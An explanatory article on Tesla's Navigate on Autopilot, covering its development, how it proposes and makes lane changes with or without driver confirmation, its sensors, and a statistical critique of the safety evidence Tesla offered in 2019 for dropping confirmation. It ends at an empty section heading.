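# Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot and the end of driver confirmation for lane changes

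## What was Navigate on Autopilot, and what came before it?

Navigate on Autopilot is a highway driver-assistance feature that Tesla released in the United States on 26 October 2018. After the driver enters a destination and turns the feature on, the car keeps its lane and following distance, changes lanes, takes interchanges and leaves at the right exit, from on-ramp to off-ramp. The driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car. In the first release, the driver also had to confirm each lane change with the turn-signal stalk. In April 2019, Tesla let US owners turn off this requirement, which allowed the car to change lanes unless the driver stopped it. Tesla's 2026 owner's manual lists the feature under a new name, *Navigate on Autosteer*, with confirmation on by default.

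Navigate on Autopilot is Level 2 driver assistance. The levels come from a scale launched in 2014 by SAE International, an engineers' association that sets many of the car industry's standards. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). At Level 2, a system steers and controls speed together while the human remains the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a coalition that teaches the public about automated cars, says people are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. The person in the driver's seat stops being the driver only at Level 3 and above, and only while the system is on.

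A car's automation level depends on what the human must do, so a car that picks its own lanes and exits is still Level 2 as long as somebody has to supervise it. Navigate on Autopilot therefore remained at Level 2 when Tesla dropped the requirement that drivers confirm lane changes.

### Autopilot in 2015

Navigate on Autopilot builds on two older functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Autosteer detects the lane markings and steers to keep the car between them, and it runs only when the cruise control is on. The NTSB, the US federal board that investigates transport accidents, judged the combination consistent with Level 2 automation in its report on a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida.

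The NTSB investigators also worked out how little a driver had to do. Tesla's owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The car checked this by sensing slight turning force on the steering wheel, and the weight of resting hands was enough. In version 7.1, the software in the crashed car, between one and five minutes could pass after a driver let go at more than 45 mph before the first warning appeared on the instrument panel. A chime followed, then a louder chime, then a last message. If the driver ignored all of these, the car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. A driver on a straight highway could therefore go minutes without doing anything, but the car would not change lanes until the driver acted.

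Autosteer reached owners through an over-the-air update, software that Tesla sends wirelessly to cars it has already sold. Korosec's *Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2015) described how Model S cars with the right equipment gained steering and lane changing overnight. Before a wide release, Tesla tests unfinished software with owners in its Early Access Program. Electrek, a news site that covers Tesla, put their number at about 600 to 700 for version 7.0, the update that contained Autosteer. They had the software in mid-August 2015, two months before other owners. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called Autosteer a "public beta" at its launch (The Christian Science Monitor, *Tesla Motors goes 'no hands' with autopilot software*). Tesla still labelled it a beta feature in its manual of early 2026.

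Version 7.0 also brought Auto Lane Change. News reports overstated what it did. In the Associated Press report *Tesla's autopilot lets cars drive, change lanes themselves*, Durbin (2015) wrote that the new system "lets cars change lanes by themselves". The car did only the steering, and the driver still had to do everything else.

With Autosteer on, the driver signaled and the car changed lanes by itself "when it's safe to do so", according to Tesla's release notes as given in *Tesla Software Update 7.0 with Autopilot features is here*, a page from EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories. In an owner's manual for the same generation of cars, Tesla made the driver responsible for judging "whether a lane change is safe and appropriate", although the wording of the release notes alone suggests that the car made that judgement.

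The manual sets out the procedure. The driver looks around, checks the blind spots and the lane markings, and then signals. The car moves over only if several conditions hold:

- Autosteer is steering and the speed is at least 30 mph.
- Nothing obstructs the camera's view.
- The car detects no vehicle in the blind spot.
- The ultrasonic sensors, which work at short range, find nothing as far as the centre of the target lane.

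Halfway through a lane change, the car also has to detect the outer marking of the new lane. If it cannot, both Auto Lane Change and Autosteer switch off, and the driver has to take over the steering. The driver has to signal separately for each lane they want to cross.

The manual shows more clearly than the release notes that in 2015 only the driver could be relied on to check the traffic. In it, Tesla warned that Auto Lane Change could not detect traffic approaching in the lane the driver wanted to enter, especially "fast moving vehicles from the rear". Such vehicles are one of the main dangers of a highway lane change.

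### Enhanced Autopilot, 2016

A year later Tesla was advertising lane changes that needed no signal from the driver. On 19 October 2016 it announced, in a post reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016), that every car it was building now had the hardware for full self-driving. Buyers could add Enhanced Autopilot, the software package that would eventually include Navigate on Autopilot, for $5,000, according to Fortune (2017). Tesla promised more from a more expensive package, Full Self-Driving, but it still requires a supervising driver in the cars Tesla sells to consumers.

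CleanTechnica's *Tesla Self-Driving Car Video & More Details* (2016) reproduces passages copied that week from Tesla's website, describing what Enhanced Autopilot would do on a highway. The car would "determine which lane you need to be in and when" and look for chances to move to a faster lane when stuck behind slower traffic. At the exit, it would leave the freeway, slow down and return control to the driver. The passages don't mention asking the driver first, and by December Tesla's site promised that the car would "automatically change lanes without requiring driver input", as quoted in Yvkoff's *Tesla Rolls Out Autopilot Software Update* (2016).

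Tesla therefore included lane changes without driver confirmation in its first advertisement for the product, two and a half years before it offered them to customers at large. The confirmation requirement came later, as a restriction on the original plan.

Tesla had expected to send the software out in December 2016, subject to regulatory approval. Yvkoff reported that owners instead got a side collision warning, a speed-limit aid, automatic headlights and a display that adjusted itself that month. Their new cars did not yet have Autosteer, which the previous generation had used for a year. Version 8.1, which Fortune (2017) covered in March, gave the new cars Auto Lane Change, but the driver still had to start each change with the turn signal.

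Some owners sued Tesla in April 2017, complaining that it had made them "beta testers of half-baked software" that was dangerous to use. Tesla called the suit a "disingenuous attempt to secure attorney's fee". The case settled for $5.4 million, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm that represented the owners. The settlement did not establish whether the software was as dangerous as they alleged. Tesla had publicly promised the highway feature for December 2016, and it arrived 22 months later.

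### October 2018

The promised feature appeared as Navigate on Autopilot in test versions of Tesla's version 9 software. On 2 October 2018, Electrek (2018) reported that Tesla had already pushed three versions to its early access testers. The main difference between them seemed to be that the car could no longer start a lane change without the driver's confirmation. Three days later, Electrek (2018) reported that early builds let testers choose whether the car changed lanes automatically or waited for them to use the turn signal, while later builds required the signal. The site relied on unnamed sources for this, but the software that customers received a few weeks later matched their account.

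On 5 October Musk announced that version 9 was going to all owners without Navigate on Autopilot, which needed "a few more weeks of validation". He added that a general solution for self-driving that works well everywhere was extremely difficult. He named no particular fault, so it is hard to tell whether lane changes were the only reason for the delay. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, told its readers that the delayed feature would get the car into the correct lane for the next highway, "even changing lanes as needed", and return control to the driver at the off-ramp. The feature was meant for owners with Enhanced Autopilot on any Model 3, or on a Model S or Model X built since October 2016.

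The wait lasted three weeks. Teslarati, another Tesla news site, reported that Tesla first sent the feature to a limited group of drivers in update 2018.42. Those drivers had to use the stalk to start each lane change the car suggested. The general release in the United States began within days, on 26 October according to Autoblog (2018).

Tesla's announcement, which Electrek printed in full in *Tesla releases demo of Navigate on Autopilot with details on the rollout*, describes a feature that guides the car from on-ramp to off-ramp "with driver supervision". Tesla released it to US customers who had bought Enhanced Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and planned to release it in other countries after validating it there and getting regulatory approval. The car would suggest route-based lane changes to stay on the navigation route and speed-based ones to stay close to the set speed. Drivers could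 adjust the speed-based suggestions or turn them off. For both kinds, the driver had to move the stalk before the car would change lanes.

Tesla presented the confirmation as a safety measure, writing that use of the stalk let it "ensure that drivers are paying attention at the exact moment they need to". In the same post, it told customers that future versions would let them waive the requirement, and that they would remain responsible for the car either way. Musk said that option would take about 10 million more miles of driving. But if Tesla relied on the stalk to ensure attention, waiving the confirmation would remove that safeguard, and Tesla did not say in the post what would replace it.

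Tesla's post also said that owners with Enhanced Autopilot had driven "tens of millions of miles" since version 9 came out, in support of validating the feature. Most of those cars almost certainly weren't using it, because Tesla had withheld it from them until that week. The figure gives some indication of how much driving data Tesla could collect in three weeks, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the car chose and made its own lane changes.

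### Who decides, and what happens if the driver does nothing

Here, a confirmation is a deliberate act by the driver without which a proposed lane change does not happen. A veto, which Tesla calls a cancellation, stops a lane change that would otherwise go ahead. Drivers who got Navigate on Autopilot in October 2018 had to confirm lane changes. In April 2019, Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019) announced an option to remove that step. According to Autoblog (2019), a car with this option turned on would make the lane changes it determined were necessary and safe, and drivers who did not want one would have to cancel it.

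| Function | Who decides on the lane change | Who must act | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Lane Change (from October 2015) | The driver | The driver checks the traffic and signals, then the car steers | The car stays in its lane |
| Navigate on Autopilot with confirmation (from October 2018) | The car proposes and the driver decides | The driver confirms with the stalk, then the car steers | The car stays in its lane |
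| Navigate on Autopilot without confirmation (optional from April 2019) | The car, unless the driver vetoes | The driver acts only to stop the change | The car changes lanes |

Drivers moved the stalk to change lanes with both Auto Lane Change and the 2018 release of Navigate on Autopilot. With Auto Lane Change, the driver had to decide when to overtake, whereas Navigate on Autopilot suggested lane changes on the screen for the driver to confirm. Under both systems, a driver who was looking at a phone stayed in lane, and at worst sat behind a truck or missed an exit. Once the owner has switched confirmation off, the car changes lanes when the software chooses, even if the driver is distracted, and Tesla holds the driver as responsible for the result as it did in 2015.

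## How does it choose and carry out a lane change or an exit?

Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual* (2020), in its North American edition, covers most steps of a trip that a driver in the United States might have made in early 2020, entering a destination in the car and taking an interstate highway for the middle of the route. It covers them both for drivers who confirm lane changes and for those who have turned confirmation off.

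### Getting onto the highway

Before the car can use the feature, its cameras have to calibrate themselves. This typically takes 20 to 25 miles of driving, according to the Model S manual that Tesla (2020) issued for the same software version. The owner also has to download the latest maps over Wi-Fi, then turn on Autosteer and Navigate on Autopilot in the settings.

If the route to the driver's destination includes a controlled-access road, meaning a highway that traffic joins and leaves by ramps, a Navigate on Autopilot button appears in the list of turns. The driver can press the button for that trip, or change a setting so that the feature is ready at the start of every trip. The car doesn't steer itself until the driver starts Autosteer by pushing the gear lever down twice in a Model 3, or pulling the cruise stalk twice in a Model S or Model X. Tesla gave these instructions in release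 notes reproduced by Not a Tesla App, a site that tracks the company's software.

If Autosteer is running when the car reaches the highway, Navigate on Autopilot starts automatically. The display changes from two blue lines marking the lane to a single blue line in front of the car. A driver who misses this may not realise that the car can now propose or make lane changes. Tesla advertised the feature as working from on-ramp to off-ramp, but its manual does not describe how the car merges from a ramp into traffic.

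### Reasons for a lane change

If the driver has set the cruise control to 70 mph and comes up behind a truck doing 60, a speed-based lane change would take the car past the truck without exceeding 70. The driver can turn these changes off or choose how readily the car suggests them, from Mild through Average to Mad Max. Autoblog reported when the feature came out that the car suggests a change in Mild when traffic is moving significantly slower than the set speed, and in Mad Max when traffic is just a bit slower.

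Tesla doesn't give the thresholds in miles per hour, so a driver can only learn by experience whether a truck doing 66 would trigger a suggestion. Tesla promises that even in Mad Max the car "will only change lanes when safe to do so", but it doesn't explain whether the more aggressive settings make the car accept a smaller gap in the next lane. The size of that gap matters more for safety than how often the car overtakes.

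After passing the truck, the car displays a prompt to return to the right-hand lane, so that drivers don't linger in the passing lane. Tesla's 2026 manual lists a separate switch for this prompt, called *Exit Passing Lane*, that is not in the 2020 manual.

As the exit approaches, the car may need to get into the correct lane by making a route-based lane change, a feature the driver can't turn off separately. If the driver's navigation setting allows carpool lanes, the car always includes them where they exist; otherwise, it never uses them. In the same manual, Tesla warns that Navigate on Autopilot may not recognise lanes reserved for carpools, bicycles or emergency vehicles, so the right setting doesn't guarantee that the car will stay out of a restricted lane.

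### A lane change with confirmation

Confirmation is on unless the owner turns it off. A lane change then goes as follows:

1. The car shows the proposed path on the display, as a gray line. For a route-based change, it also shows a message at the top of the list of turns.
2. The driver checks the traffic and moves the turn-signal stalk in the direction of the change. In a Model S, pulling the Autopilot stalk also works.
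3. If the driver has not confirmed within three seconds, the car sounds a chime as a reminder and stays in its lane.
4. Once the driver confirms, the car steers into the next lane if it finds the way clear.

If a driver ignores a route-based proposal and misses the exit, the navigation system works out a new route.

The manual's instructions for Auto Lane Change list the conditions the car checks before changing lanes. The manual doesn't repeat the list for Navigate on Autopilot, but the same conditions presumably apply. They are close to the 2015 conditions, except that the cameras now help the ultrasonic sensors check the target lane. The lane markings must also permit a change.

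If the car is halfway through a lane change and can't detect the far marking of the new lane, it now returns to its original lane. In 2015, it switched off its steering instead.

Starting with software version 9 in autumn 2018, the lane line on the display turns red if the turn signal is on and the target lane is occupied. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Improves Visibility & Safety With Autopilot's New Full 360 Degree View* (2018) adds that the car will not change lanes then.

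### A lane change without confirmation

The owner turns confirmation off in a setting called *Require Lane Change Confirmation*. Customers got this option in April 2019, but Tesla had already mentioned it in release notes for an early build of version 9, which appear in Not Tesla App's *Update 2018.39.1* (2019). The notes support Electrek's report that the first testers could choose whether to confirm.

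With the setting off, the car does the following:

1. It notifies the driver of the coming lane change.
2. It switches on the turn signal.
3. It checks for vehicles and objects.
4. It moves into the next lane when it finds the move appropriate.

Tesla explained in its April 2019 post that the notification gives drivers a chance to check their surroundings and cancel the lane change before the car makes it. Tesla doesn't state how long drivers have in the post, the release notes or the manual, though drivers who have to veto lane changes need that figure. The closest it comes is a warning in the manual that lane changes "can occur quickly and suddenly".

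The owner can choose a chime, a steering wheel vibration, both, or *Off*. The vibration works only in cars made after August 2017. Tesla doesn't specify in the manual what warning remains with *Off*. The visual prompt most likely does, because none of the four choices concerns the display and Tesla described the chime in its April 2019 post as an addition to "a default visual prompt". The turn signal also still comes on, with a flashing arrow and, according to the Model S manual, a clicking sound.

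In a Model 3, the prompt and the arrow appear on the center touchscreen because the car has no instrument panel behind the steering wheel. Tesla tells drivers who have turned confirmation off to watch the road ahead. A driver who follows that advice and has chosen *Off* may get no warning except the click of the turn signal.

### Hands on the wheel

In both the 2019 post and the release notes, Tesla says the car makes unconfirmed lane changes only if it detects the driver's hands on the wheel. As in 2015, the car senses slight force on the wheel. According to the Model S manual, it also counts the driver's hands as on the wheel when the driver presses a steering-wheel button, makes an adjustment with the cruise lever or moves the turn signal.

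A driver can meet this condition while looking at a phone, with one hand resting on the wheel. Confirming with the stalk doesn't prove that the driver has checked the mirrors either, but it requires a response to that lane change. Tesla doesn't specify how recently the car must have detected the driver's hands before it changes lanes.

If the car detects no hands on the wheel for a while, its warnings escalate much as they did in 2015, and it still stops if the driver never responds. A driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings loses Autosteer for the rest of the drive.

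### How to stop it

The driver can cancel a single lane change by moving the turn signal or by touching a pop-up on the touchscreen. Tesla described both methods in its 2019 post, but the 2020 manual's instructions for Navigate on Autopilot cover only how to cancel the whole feature or Autosteer. The list here combines the post with the Model S manual.

| What the driver does | What stops | What keeps running |
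|---|---|---|
| Moves the turn signal or touches the pop-up | The lane change | Navigate on Autopilot, as Tesla's wording implies |
| Touches the Navigate on Autopilot button in the list of turns | Navigate on Autopilot | Autosteer and cruise control |
| Takes over the steering | Autosteer, and Navigate on Autopilot with it | Cruise control |
| Presses the brake or pushes the cruise lever away | Autosteer and cruise control | Nothing |

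Shifting gear or opening a door also cancels Autosteer, as does going faster than 90 mph or an intervention by the automatic emergency brakes.

Drivers who see a car coming up beside them will probably grab the steering wheel first. That stops the lane change, but cruise control stays on and can still accelerate the car towards the set speed. The driver has to brake or push the lever to stop the acceleration as well.

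### What the car can see behind and beside it

In 2015, Tesla warned that Auto Lane Change could not detect fast vehicles approaching from behind in the next lane. The cars it built from October 2016 were much better equipped to do this, with eight cameras instead of one, along with twelve ultrasonic sensors and a forward-facing radar. The NTSB reported that a Tesla in a crash it investigated had two cameras facing rearward from the sides of the car. The Auto Lane Change instructions in the 2020 Model S manual no longer include the warning about fast vehicles, but they still tell drivers to check their blind spots before every change.

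An owners' forum thread, *AP2.0 cameras capabilities and limitations*, lists the range of each camera. Current Automotive's *The Ultimate Guide to Tesla Autopilot* gives the figures for the radar and ultrasonic sensors in cars built between August 2017 and March 2019.

| Sensor | Direction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Three cameras behind the windshield | Ahead | 60, 150 and 250 m |
| Two cameras in the door pillars | Ahead and to the side | 80 m |
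| Two cameras on the front fenders | To the side and behind | 100 m |
| One camera above the rear license plate | Behind | 50 m |
| Radar behind the front bumper | Ahead | About 170 m (558 ft) |
| Twelve ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers | Around the car, at close range | About 8 m (26 ft) |

Only cameras can detect a car approaching from far behind. A car going 30 mph faster than the Tesla covers 100 metres in about seven and a half seconds, but it crosses the range of the ultrasonic sensors in little more than half a second. Electronic Design, describing the earlier Model S, notes that these sensors mainly tracked nearby objects moving at low relative speed. They are useful for detecting a car that is already alongside, but they would detect a fast-approaching one too late.

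The 100-metre figure is probably generous for this purpose. The fender cameras point backwards at an angle of about 45 degrees, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's cameras around placed strategically around the vehicle*. A car 100 metres back in the next lane is almost directly behind the Tesla, so it would appear near the edge of the picture. The software also has to judge how fast that car is approaching, and a camera's range doesn't indicate how well the software can do this.

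According to Tesla's manuals, low sun, heavy rain, snow and dirt on a camera can interfere with the system. Autosteer can also have trouble with hills, toll booths and worn lane markings, or when the car follows another vehicle so closely that it blocks the cameras' view.

Tesla later dropped every sensor in the table except the cameras. It stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021 and to the Model S and Model X in February 2022, according to Nedelea's *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (2022). Electrek's *Tesla announces it's moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022) reported that Tesla then moved to drop the ultrasonic sensors. In 2023 Tesla issued a service bulletin, *Disable Front Radar Sensor*, for some Model S cars it had already built.

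The radar had covered only the area ahead, so removing it didn't change how the car detected traffic coming from behind. Removing the ultrasonic sensors did affect lane changes, because it left only the cameras to detect a vehicle alongside.

### Interchanges and the exit

When the car nears the exit or an interchange on its route, it switches on the turn signal and steers onto the ramp unless the driver intervenes. With the default settings, the driver confirms the lane changes that lead up to an exit, but Tesla describes no confirmation for taking the exit itself.

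Tesla warns that the car will sometimes stay on the highway when the route calls for an exit, and that the driver must be ready to steer onto the ramp. It also tells drivers never to depend on the feature to determine the appropriate lane at an off-ramp. These warnings are unusually broad because they cover choosing lanes and taking exits, which Tesla sold the feature to do. However, Tesla gives no failure rates, and a carmaker has legal reasons to warn about rare faults as well as common ones.

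Construction zones, complicated cloverleaf interchanges and ramps with several lanes are harder still. If the system can't determine which lane to take, the screen shows a message that the car is trying to manoeuvre and may need help. The driver must then be ready to act immediately, possibly in the middle of the interchange. Tesla also warns that the feature may not detect stationary objects or oncoming vehicles, and asks drivers to take extra care at exits because obstacles can appear suddenly.

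On the off-ramp, the touchscreen briefly counts down the distance to the point where Navigate on Autopilot will end. Three tones then sound, and the two blue lane lines of Autosteer replace the single blue line. The car no longer follows the route, but Autosteer and cruise control keep steering and holding its speed until the driver cancels them. Tesla had promised on its website in 2016 that the car would return control to the driver after the exit.

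There is often a traffic light or stop sign at the end of the ramp. In the 2020 manual, Tesla makes the driver responsible for stopping there and yielding to other traffic. US cars could sound a chime if they detected that the driver was about to run a red light or stop sign, but this warning did not apply the brakes. Drivers who take the three tones to mean that they are back in control could approach a junction with the car still steering itself on a city street, where Tesla instructs drivers not to use Autosteer.

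## Why did Tesla drop the confirmation, and what evidence did it offer?

Tesla said it let owners turn off confirmation because drivers who had tried the car without it liked it. It cited about half a million miles of testing as evidence that the change was safe, and compared the two versions in one sentence, without giving a crash count. In the spring of 2019, Tesla was also running low on cash and telling investors that its cars would soon drive themselves. These circumstances may have affected the timing, but that is an inference.

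### From the earnings call to the investor event

Musk announced the change on 30 January 2019, in a call with investors about the previous quarter's results. He said that within a few weeks Tesla would offer "the option of removing stalk confirmation" wherever regulators approved it, and that he expected this to include the United States (Electrek, 2019).

On the same call, Musk said that Tesla already had "full self-driving capability" on highways, from on-ramp to exit, which doesn't fit a Level 2 system. Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor who studies how people interact with automated cars, told Business Insider that no company had a system that could drive on the highway without human attention. "He's wrong, but it's his job to sell cars," she said. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Navigant, thought Musk was putting customers at risk because drivers are generally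 bad at monitoring Level 2 systems. Electrek's writer had driven long highway distances with the feature without touching the controls, but still rejected Musk's description because the car could make dangerous mistakes.

Musk also seems to have said that Tesla had required confirmation until then to take care of any "strange corner cases", meaning rare situations that the software might handle badly, though the transcript in Tesla's *TSLA Q4 2018 Earnings Call* (2019) is garbled at this point. Three months earlier, Tesla had told customers that the stalk ensured they were paying attention at the right moment. It matters which explanation is correct, because Tesla can drop a check for software faults after fixing enough of them, but better software doesn't keep drivers attentive.

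Electrek (2019) reported that by mid-March, members of the Early Access Program had been testing the new version for weeks. On 17 March, Musk wrote on Twitter that Tesla had begun releasing it a few days earlier. He described the method as "Always starts slow, find rare corner case issues, fix them, continue rollout". A gradual release limits the harm from a fault that shows up quickly, but it is less useful against one that causes a crash once in several million miles. Only 17 days passed between Musk's tweet and the start of the general US release on 3 April.

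At a Tesla investor event about self-driving on 22 April, Stuart Bowers, a vice president of engineering, described driving without confirmation. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* quotes him as saying, "You can sit there, relax, put your hand on the wheel," and oversee what the car is doing. He added that Tesla was seeing "over 100,000 automated lane changes per day". Musk told the same audience that by about the second quarter of 2020, Tesla expected to be confident that people in its cars could look out of the window.

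### Nine million lane changes

In its announcement of 3 April, Tesla published three figures:

- Drivers had travelled more than 66 million miles with Navigate on Autopilot since its release.
- Cars had "successfully executed" more than 9 million suggested lane changes.
- Tesla's own testers and Early Access members had driven more than half a million miles with confirmation turned off.

The first two figures work out to one lane change every 7.3 miles, or about nine an hour at 65 mph, which is believable for highway driving. At that rate, drivers had to move the stalk and look at the traffic about every seven minutes to confirm lane changes.

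Tesla gave a figure only for successful lane changes. It didn't say how many suggestions drivers ignored or how many lane changes the car began and then abandoned, so nobody outside the company could work out a failure rate. Musk had been more specific about traffic lights on the January call, when he guessed that the software recognised them correctly about 98% of the time and said it needed to reach something like 99.999%. Tesla's statement about lane changes is compatible with a 99.999% success rate, which would mean about 90 failures in 9 million attempts, but also with 99.9%, which would mean about 9,000.

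A larger problem is that in nearly all of these lane changes, the driver had been asked to check the traffic and had approved the move before the car made it. At one lane change per 7.3 miles, half a million miles without confirmation would include about 68,000 lane changes, less than 1% of the 9 million.

Suppose the software suggests 10,000 lane changes and 20 of them would cut off a car coming up fast from behind. Drivers who check their mirrors ignore those 20 and confirm the others. Tesla has a record of 9,980 successful lane changes and no failures. If those drivers turn confirmation off, the software makes the same 20 mistakes, and each one goes ahead unless the driver notices and cancels it in time. Tesla could not have predicted those mistakes from the earlier record.

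The ignored suggestions are therefore the most interesting ones. Drivers also ignore suggestions for harmless reasons, such as not being in a hurry, so Tesla would have had to identify the dangerous ones. It probably had some of the data it needed. Musk said on the January call that about 300,000 cars were sending data to Tesla, including video clips from moments when the driver intervened. At the April event he also indicated, as CleanTechnica understood him, that the software kept learning when Autopilot was off. Tesla could have looked at what the traffic did after a driver ignored a suggestion and published how often the lane change would have been unsafe, but its announcement contains no such figure.

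### Half a million miles without confirmation

The half-million miles of testing are better evidence, because the car changed lanes without driver confirmation. But they equal little more than one day of ordinary use. Owners had driven an average of about 415,000 miles a day with the feature in the 159 days between its release and Tesla's announcement.

Tesla didn't say how many crashes its testers had, but it published a safety report that same month, which Electrek (2019) covered. Tesla reported one accident per 2.87 million miles with Autopilot engaged in the first quarter of 2019, and cited NHTSA data that put the US average at one crash per 436,000 miles.

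At the US average rate, 500,000 miles would produce an average of 1.15 crashes. If crashes happen independently, an average American driver would have had about a 32% chance (e^(−1.15)) of completing Tesla's test without a crash, and about a 97% chance of having three or fewer.

The same calculation works for other crash rates:

| Assumed crash rate | Expected crashes in 500,000 miles | Chance of no crash |
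|---|---|---|
| US average (one per 436,000 miles) | 1.15 | 32% |
| Tesla's Autopilot rate (one per 2.87 million miles) | 0.17 | 84% |
| Twice the Autopilot rate | 0.35 | 71% |
| Five times the Autopilot rate | 0.87 | 42% |

So even if turning off confirmation had made Autopilot five times as likely to crash, the testers would have had a 42% chance of not finding out from crashes.

Even if the drivers had no crashes in half a million miles, the test could not have ruled out a crash rate as high as one per 167,000 miles, which is 2.6 times the US average and 17 times Tesla's rate for Autopilot. Statisticians often set this limit at the highest rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time. That is the rate that produces three crashes on average, since e^(−3) is about 0.05.

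Tesla would have needed about 8.6 million miles without a crash to show, with the same confidence, that driving without confirmation was no worse than Autopilot in general. In practice it would have needed more, because a system exactly as safe as the Autopilot average would have only a 5% chance of going that far without a crash. In October 2018, Musk had said that the option would take about 10 million more miles of driving. That would have been about the right amount with confirmation off, but Tesla's customers drove several times that distance with it on.

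### "Comparable levels of safety"

Tesla based its case on driver takeovers rather than crashes. It wrote that its team regularly studied moments when drivers had taken over, and had concluded that, "when used properly," the two versions offered "comparable levels of safety." Studying takeovers makes sense because they are far more common than crashes, so carmakers can learn from them faster, and they can reveal a fault before anybody gets hurt.

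But takeovers are hard to compare between the two versions. A driver can ignore a bad suggestion that needs confirmation without taking over, but has to cancel the lane change or grab the wheel if the car acts on the same decision without asking. The two versions could therefore have equal takeover rates even if their software differed in quality. Tesla gave neither the rates nor its definition of a takeover, and didn't explain whether cancelling a lane change with the turn signal counted as one.

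A review of takeovers also misses unsafe lane changes that the driver doesn't react to. If another car brakes and nobody crashes, the driver may never know. These failures should be more common among distracted drivers, and the testers were probably less distracted than most, because they were employees and volunteers who knew they were trying out unfinished software. Ordinary owners who have used a feature for a year may watch it less closely.

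Tesla further weakened the claim by limiting it to cars "used properly". Confirmation makes the most difference for a driver who is looking at a phone, and that driver isn't using the feature properly. If Tesla left improper use out of the comparison, it left out much of the risk that confirmation was there to reduce. The claim could well be true of attentive drivers, but it doesn't show what would happen among all the people who were about to get the option.

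### The wider Autopilot crash figures

When Business Insider asked Tesla about Musk's January comment, a representative pointed to a page of accident rates for Tesla cars with and without Autopilot. Those figures can't show the effect of confirmation, because they combine Navigate on Autopilot with ordinary Autosteer and don't separate confirmed from unconfirmed lane changes.

| Quarter | Miles per accident with Autopilot |
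|---|---|
| July to September 2018 | 3.34 million |
| October to December 2018 | 2.91 million |
| January to March 2019 | 2.87 million |
| April to June 2019 | About 3.3 million |

Leftlane News' *Tesla's Q4 safety report shows slight increase in Autopilot accident rate* gives the 2018 figures. The last figure is derived from the headline of CleanTechnica's *Teslas With Autopilot On Go 6.6× Further Than US Average Before Crashing* (2019) and the updated US average of one crash per 498,000 miles that Tesla used in that report.

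Tesla's quarterly accident rates don't show whether Navigate on Autopilot, or letting owners turn confirmation off, made driving safer or more dangerous. The accident rate with Autopilot got worse in the quarter when Navigate on Autopilot came out and improved in the quarter when owners could first turn confirmation off. But the rate without Autopilot also moved a lot, from one accident per 1.92 million miles to one per 1.58 million between the third and fourth quarters of 2018, and winter weather alone might explain changes of this size.

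The comparison with the US average is weak too. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile, while the national figure covers every kind of road. Leftlane News noted that Tesla counts both confirmed accidents and "crash-like events" registered by the car's sensors, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Tesla also changed the comparison group for its own cars. In April, it gave one accident per 1.76 million miles for driving without Autopilot. In July, it gave that same figure only for driving without Autopilot but with its active safety features, and a worse one, 1.26 million, for driving with neither.

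### 100,000 lane changes a day

Bowers's figure at the investor event sounds much more impressive than half a million test miles. People who repeat it sometimes add that these lane changes had caused no accidents. CleanTechnica's quotation from Bowers doesn't include that claim, so it is best to treat the claim as unverified.

It is also unclear which lane changes Bowers was counting. CleanTechnica presents his remark as being about lane changes without confirmation, but "automated" could describe any lane change in which the car steers, and he probably included confirmed ones. Cars using Navigate on Autopilot averaged about 57,000 lane changes a day from the release in October until 3 April. Tesla's sales were growing, so a total of 100,000 a day by late April, including confirmed ones, is quite plausible.

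For all 100,000 daily lane changes to have been unconfirmed, drivers would have needed to cover about 730,000 miles a day with confirmation off, assuming one lane change per 7.3 miles. That is nearly 1.8 times the average daily use of the whole feature up to 3 April, and they would have had to reach it within 19 days of the start of a gradual release. Cars may change lanes more often when confirmation is off, which would reduce the miles needed. Even so, the figure probably includes both confirmed and unconfirmed lane changes. If so, drivers had checked many of these too, as they had with the 9 million.

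In its strongest form, the claim would mean that Tesla's cars made 100,000 unconfirmed lane changes on each of the 19 days from 3 to 22 April, and that none led to an accident. Even with no accidents in those 1.9 million lane changes, the true rate could, by the same 5% standard as before, be as high as one accident per 630,000 lane changes, or one per 4.6 million miles of driving. Accidents at that rate would add about 60% to Autopilot's overall accident rate of one per 2.87 million miles.

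This would have ruled out a doubling of the accident rate, but it would not have shown that the change was harmless. A count based on the Tesla's sensors might also miss a light sideswipe, or a crash between two other cars when one swerves to avoid the Tesla.

### What larger numbers can and can't settle

Tesla has since published more data on lane changes that drivers don't confirm. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard supporting its application for European approval of a later system, FSD (Supervised), covers 513 million lane changes in North America. That is more than 7,000 times as many as the 2019 tests would have contained. Tesla reports 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD (Supervised) than when people drove Teslas manually with active safety features.

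These results reflect the car and a supervising driver together. Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over, and argues that judging the system on its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent how it is meant to be safe. It also warns that its fleet studies don't account for traffic density, weather or time of day. Because drivers may choose to use the system in easier conditions, Tesla describes the results as associations rather than proof of cause.

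The dashboard includes a measure of attention that Tesla could not have used in 2019 without watching drivers' faces. In 2.5% of the lane changes, the monitoring system had warned the driver in the previous seven seconds. Tesla presents this low percentage as a sign of high attentiveness, but it amounts to nearly 13 million lane changes.

This is much stronger evidence than Tesla offered in 2019 that supervised cars can change lanes without confirmation and rarely hit anything. It doesn't show that the 2019 release was equally safe, because FSD (Supervised) uses different software and monitors the driver partly with a cabin camera, whereas the 2019 system checked for hands on the wheel. Tesla also compares its system with manual driving, but to measure the effect of confirmation it would have to compare similar drivers on similar roads with the setting on and off.

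### Convenience and customer demand

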